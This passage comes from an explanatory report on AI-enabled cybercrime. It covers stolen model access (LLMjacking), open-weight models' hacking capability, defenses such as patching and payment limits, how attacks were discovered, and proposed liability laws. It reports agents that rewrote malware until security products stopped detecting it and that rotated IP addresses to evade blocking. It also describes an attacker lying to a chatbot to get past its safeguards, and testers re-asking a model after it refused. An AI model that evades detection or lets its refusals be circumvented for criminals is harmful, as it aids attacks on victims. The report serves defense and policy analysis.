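Sharing information matters because operators such as BOSSAI's move between models. If one developer warns the others about an internet address or a piece of malware, they can look for it in their own logs. Anthropic also gave Verizon some of the results from its 832 banned accounts for Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

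Google can combine several sources of evidence about attackers on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence of Gemini misuse, Mandiant's investigations at victim organizations and the group's own research. In one case, Google discovered an exploit that an attacker planned to use widely, and it thinks the discovery may have prevented the attack. This is uncertain, because the attacker might have failed or given up anyway.

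### Access bought from thieves

Criminals can use a commercial model without opening their own account by stealing someone else's paid access, which Google calls *LLMjacking*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises Google's findings. Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026, and in some the victim's bill reached as much as $1 million.

One group of criminals usually breaks into companies, and another runs the shops that sell subscriptions to the stolen LLM access. Google calls these shops LLM Mixers because they collect access from many victims. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys.

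Researchers outside Google have found the same trade. Pillar Security traced a campaign of break-ins to the marketplace silver.inc, which resells access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Discounts elsewhere reach 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. At that discount, the Cairn campaign's $5,000 worth of tokens would have cost $150.

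Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", which means they replace banned accounts for free. Buyers presumably wouldn't want this guarantee if bans were rare. But the sellers evidently have enough spare accounts to provide it, so a ban only delays the buyer and uses up one of the seller's accounts.

Prices suggest that the supply of stolen AI access is limited. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, even though the number of sellers rose sharply. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

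Stolen access makes a developer's monitoring much harder, because the account belongs to a real company with an ordinary history and its requests may come from many criminals at once. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike watched an attacker send nearly 200,000 requests through one hijacked account in two minutes. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's customers, but banning the account would also have cut off the honest company that owned it.

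Resellers are easier to detect because they use stolen accounts so heavily. Someone supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls on one victim's account in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. An alert for unusual spending should detect that quickly, but it probably wouldn't detect a thief who used a stolen key for a single attack, which can cost less than $200.

Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI services. In several of its cases, the victim's AI services were off until intruders used stolen keys to turn them on. Companies that don't use AI may not think to check for AI charges.

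Buying stolen access is risky for the operator too. A reseller's software has to forward every request, so whoever runs it can read the customers' instructions, and police who seize the server may be able to as well. Even an operator with no accomplices can leave a detailed record of the crime with a criminal stranger, as LockBit's affiliates did.

Attackers also steal computing power. In one case Mandiant investigated, an attacker got into an organisation's Google cloud account with a stolen access token, built a private AI system there and applied for more graphics processors at the organisation's expense. Other attackers install their own models on companies' servers, according to LB.ua. Private models running on stolen computing power are especially difficult to police, because no developer can monitor them and the operator doesn't have to pay for the hardware.

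### Open-weight models a few months behind

Developers can't monitor or ban people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and these users can usually undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The remaining protection is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which only their developers can run or license.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It compares each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

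AISI used two kinds of tests: 70 short tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a few simulated networks, including the company network in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it resembled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
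| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking even then. Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long attacks, which matter most to someone who wants to replace a team, but AISI considers this the weaker of its two comparisons because it uses few simulated networks. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the gap may be smaller than it estimated.

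The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely affected the tests. When V4-Pro refused a few tasks, the testers asked again.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with its parameters due for publication by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If 10% is its true success rate, an operator making ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

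K3 did worse on a test of writing exploits. It didn't gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did in 20 on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

Restricting access to the best closed models therefore works only for a limited time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they should match the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. Those closed models included Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI says made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 hadn't done so in July.

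### Patches, passwords and payments

Most of the attacks Google sees still depend on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. A patch works the same way against a gang, a lone operator or an agent that attacks without orders. It also works whichever model the attacker uses, so patching is the natural way to use the months of delay that a closed model's restrictions provide.

Agents reduce the time available for patching. Suppose half of all vulnerable sites install a patch within a week, half of the rest do so in the next week, and so on. An attacker who needs two weeks to turn the patch into an exploit will find 25% of the sites still vulnerable. An attacker whose agents need one day will find 91% still vulnerable. To reduce that to 25%, sites would have to patch fourteen times as fast, with half of them finished in 12 hours.

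Patching can't help against a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Google counted 22 such exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Defenders can use AI to find these flaws first. Google's agent Big Sleep looks for them, and its tool CodeMender fixes them.

Detection that depends on recognising known code becomes less useful when agents can rewrite the code with almost no effort. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report, had agents that checked whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did.

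Blocking suspicious internet addresses has a similar weakness, because agents can change addresses by themselves. They did so in the campaign that collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

It is better to make stolen passwords useless, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login. But one group that Google tracks bypassed both the password and the second check by running a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing an active access token. A token that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to the group.

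Payment controls become more important when agents make the rest of a fraud easier, because moving the money can then become the main limit. Suppose each victim agrees to send $5,000, and the fraudster has five mule accounts that can each move $20,000 a month before the bank becomes suspicious. Those accounts can take payments from 20 victims a month. If the bank halves the limit, they can take payments from only 10.

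| | 10 victims a month, without agents | 1,000 victims a month, with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Money the victims agree to send | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Money the fraudster gets under the old limit | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Money the fraudster gets under the new limit | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The stricter limit halves the takings from the fraud that uses agents but doesn't affect the small fraud, because that fraudster never reached the old limit.

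If a bank holds a large first payment to a stranger for a day, the victim has time to talk to a relative, and the fraudster's account is more likely to be closed before the money arrives. Checking the recipient's name against the name on the account makes it harder to pass off a money mule's account as an investment company's. Both measures annoy honest customers, who make nearly all payments, so banks usually apply them only to payments that look risky.

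The argument for payment controls rests mostly on reasoning, because none of the cases includes a measurement of their effect on frauds run with agents. The controls also do nothing against a spy or a saboteur, who has no proceeds to move, and they are less effective against an extortionist who is paid in cryptocurrency.

### How the known attacks came to light

It is possible to check which safeguards have actually caught people. Thirteen of the computer break-ins described earlier have a known route of discovery.

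| How investigators learned of the attack | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The operator left a server or control panel exposed | Bissa scanner, Cairn, BOSSAI, exploit_agent, three campaigns against Japan | 7 |
| The owner of a hijacked server copied the operator's files | OALABS case | 1 |
| An AI developer noticed misuse of its model | GTG-2002, GTG-1002 | 2 |
| The victim or its investigators noticed | Taiwan's government, the cloud account that Mandiant examined | 2 |
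| Police traced the gang | South Korean extortion case | 1 |

In eight of the 13 cases, investigators relied on files that the operator had left accessible. Anthropic's 2026 report adds at least four more cases: GTG-10007, GTG-20006, the French-speaking hacktivist and a French-speaking data thief known as frkoo. Including those four lowers the share to eight of 17.

Even frkoo, whose agents searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, carelessly exposed the address of one of his servers and several of his Telegram bots' access tokens. Anthropic doesn't say whether these mistakes helped it find him.

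This kind of luck may not last, because an exposed server is easy to fix. An agent that can find a company's forgotten control panel can also check whether its operator has left one exposed, and other operators can learn about the mistake from every published investigation. If operators had made half as many such mistakes, only 13 of the 17 known cases would have been discovered, and anyone counting known cases would have thought crime had fallen even though the number of attacks was the same.

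New operators will probably keep making the same mistakes for a while, especially inexperienced ones who let agents set up their servers. Agents also produce far more written evidence than a human team would. But exposed files usually help only after the damage has begun, as in the Cairn campaign.

### Proposals for new laws

Krook argues that criminal law has a *responsibility gap*, meaning that an agent can cause harm for which nobody is guilty. He considers five situations, including an agent that misbehaves without instructions, an anonymous user and a large group of agents. In each, he asks whether the user, the agent, its developer or the people it hires would be liable. Of the 20 resulting cases, he finds clear liability in one and no liability in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on matters such as what the person knew.

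The count overstates the gap, because five of the nine findings of no liability are for the agent itself, which the law treats as software. More importantly, the one clear finding of liability is for the user who deliberately orders a crime, so the law already covers a lone operator who does this. The difficulty is finding that person and proving what they did, particularly if they hid their identity and used an open-weight model that left no record with a developer.

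Krook also proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. This could partly make up for the lack of a conspiracy charge, because prosecutors could act after someone had tricked a model into helping with a crime but before the crime took place. The developer's logs would be the main evidence.

Krook acknowledges that such an offence could burden people who bypass safeguards for research or other harmless reasons. Requiring criminal intent would protect most of them, but it would bring back the problem of proving intent. The offence would be hard to define, because it isn't obvious that lying to a chatbot, as the OALABS attacker did, should count as bypassing a safeguard. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who removed a model's safeguards at home.

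Krook also proposes strict liability, which means that prosecutors don't have to prove intent or carelessness. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable for the harm it does, and he suggests a similar rule for people who release agents they know to be risky. This would take away a lone operator's excuse that the agent had acted on its own, but it could also punish an honest user for something the agent's developer might have prevented.

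Developers could also face strict liability for society-wide harms. Krook compares them to chemical manufacturers that pollute a river. A developer might argue that a criminal who tricked its model caused the harm, but Krook would accept this defence only if the trick was sophisticated. Strict liability would give developers a reason to spend more on monitoring. It might also discourage them from publishing open-weight models, and honest users would then lose the privacy and low prices those models offer.

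Krook names no statute written specifically for crimes committed with agents. He mentions European rules that require people to oversee some automated decisions, but these can't restrain a lone operator, because the criminal is the one overseeing the agents.

He also discusses proposals to tie every agent to an identified person, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. In one version, all of a person's agents would belong to a registered "algorithmic corporation" that could sign contracts and pay fines. If hosting companies, gig-work sites and payment services refused unregistered agents, the rule would also apply to open-weight models, since the check wouldn't depend on who ran the model. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous would then have to steal a registration or find someone willing to lend one.
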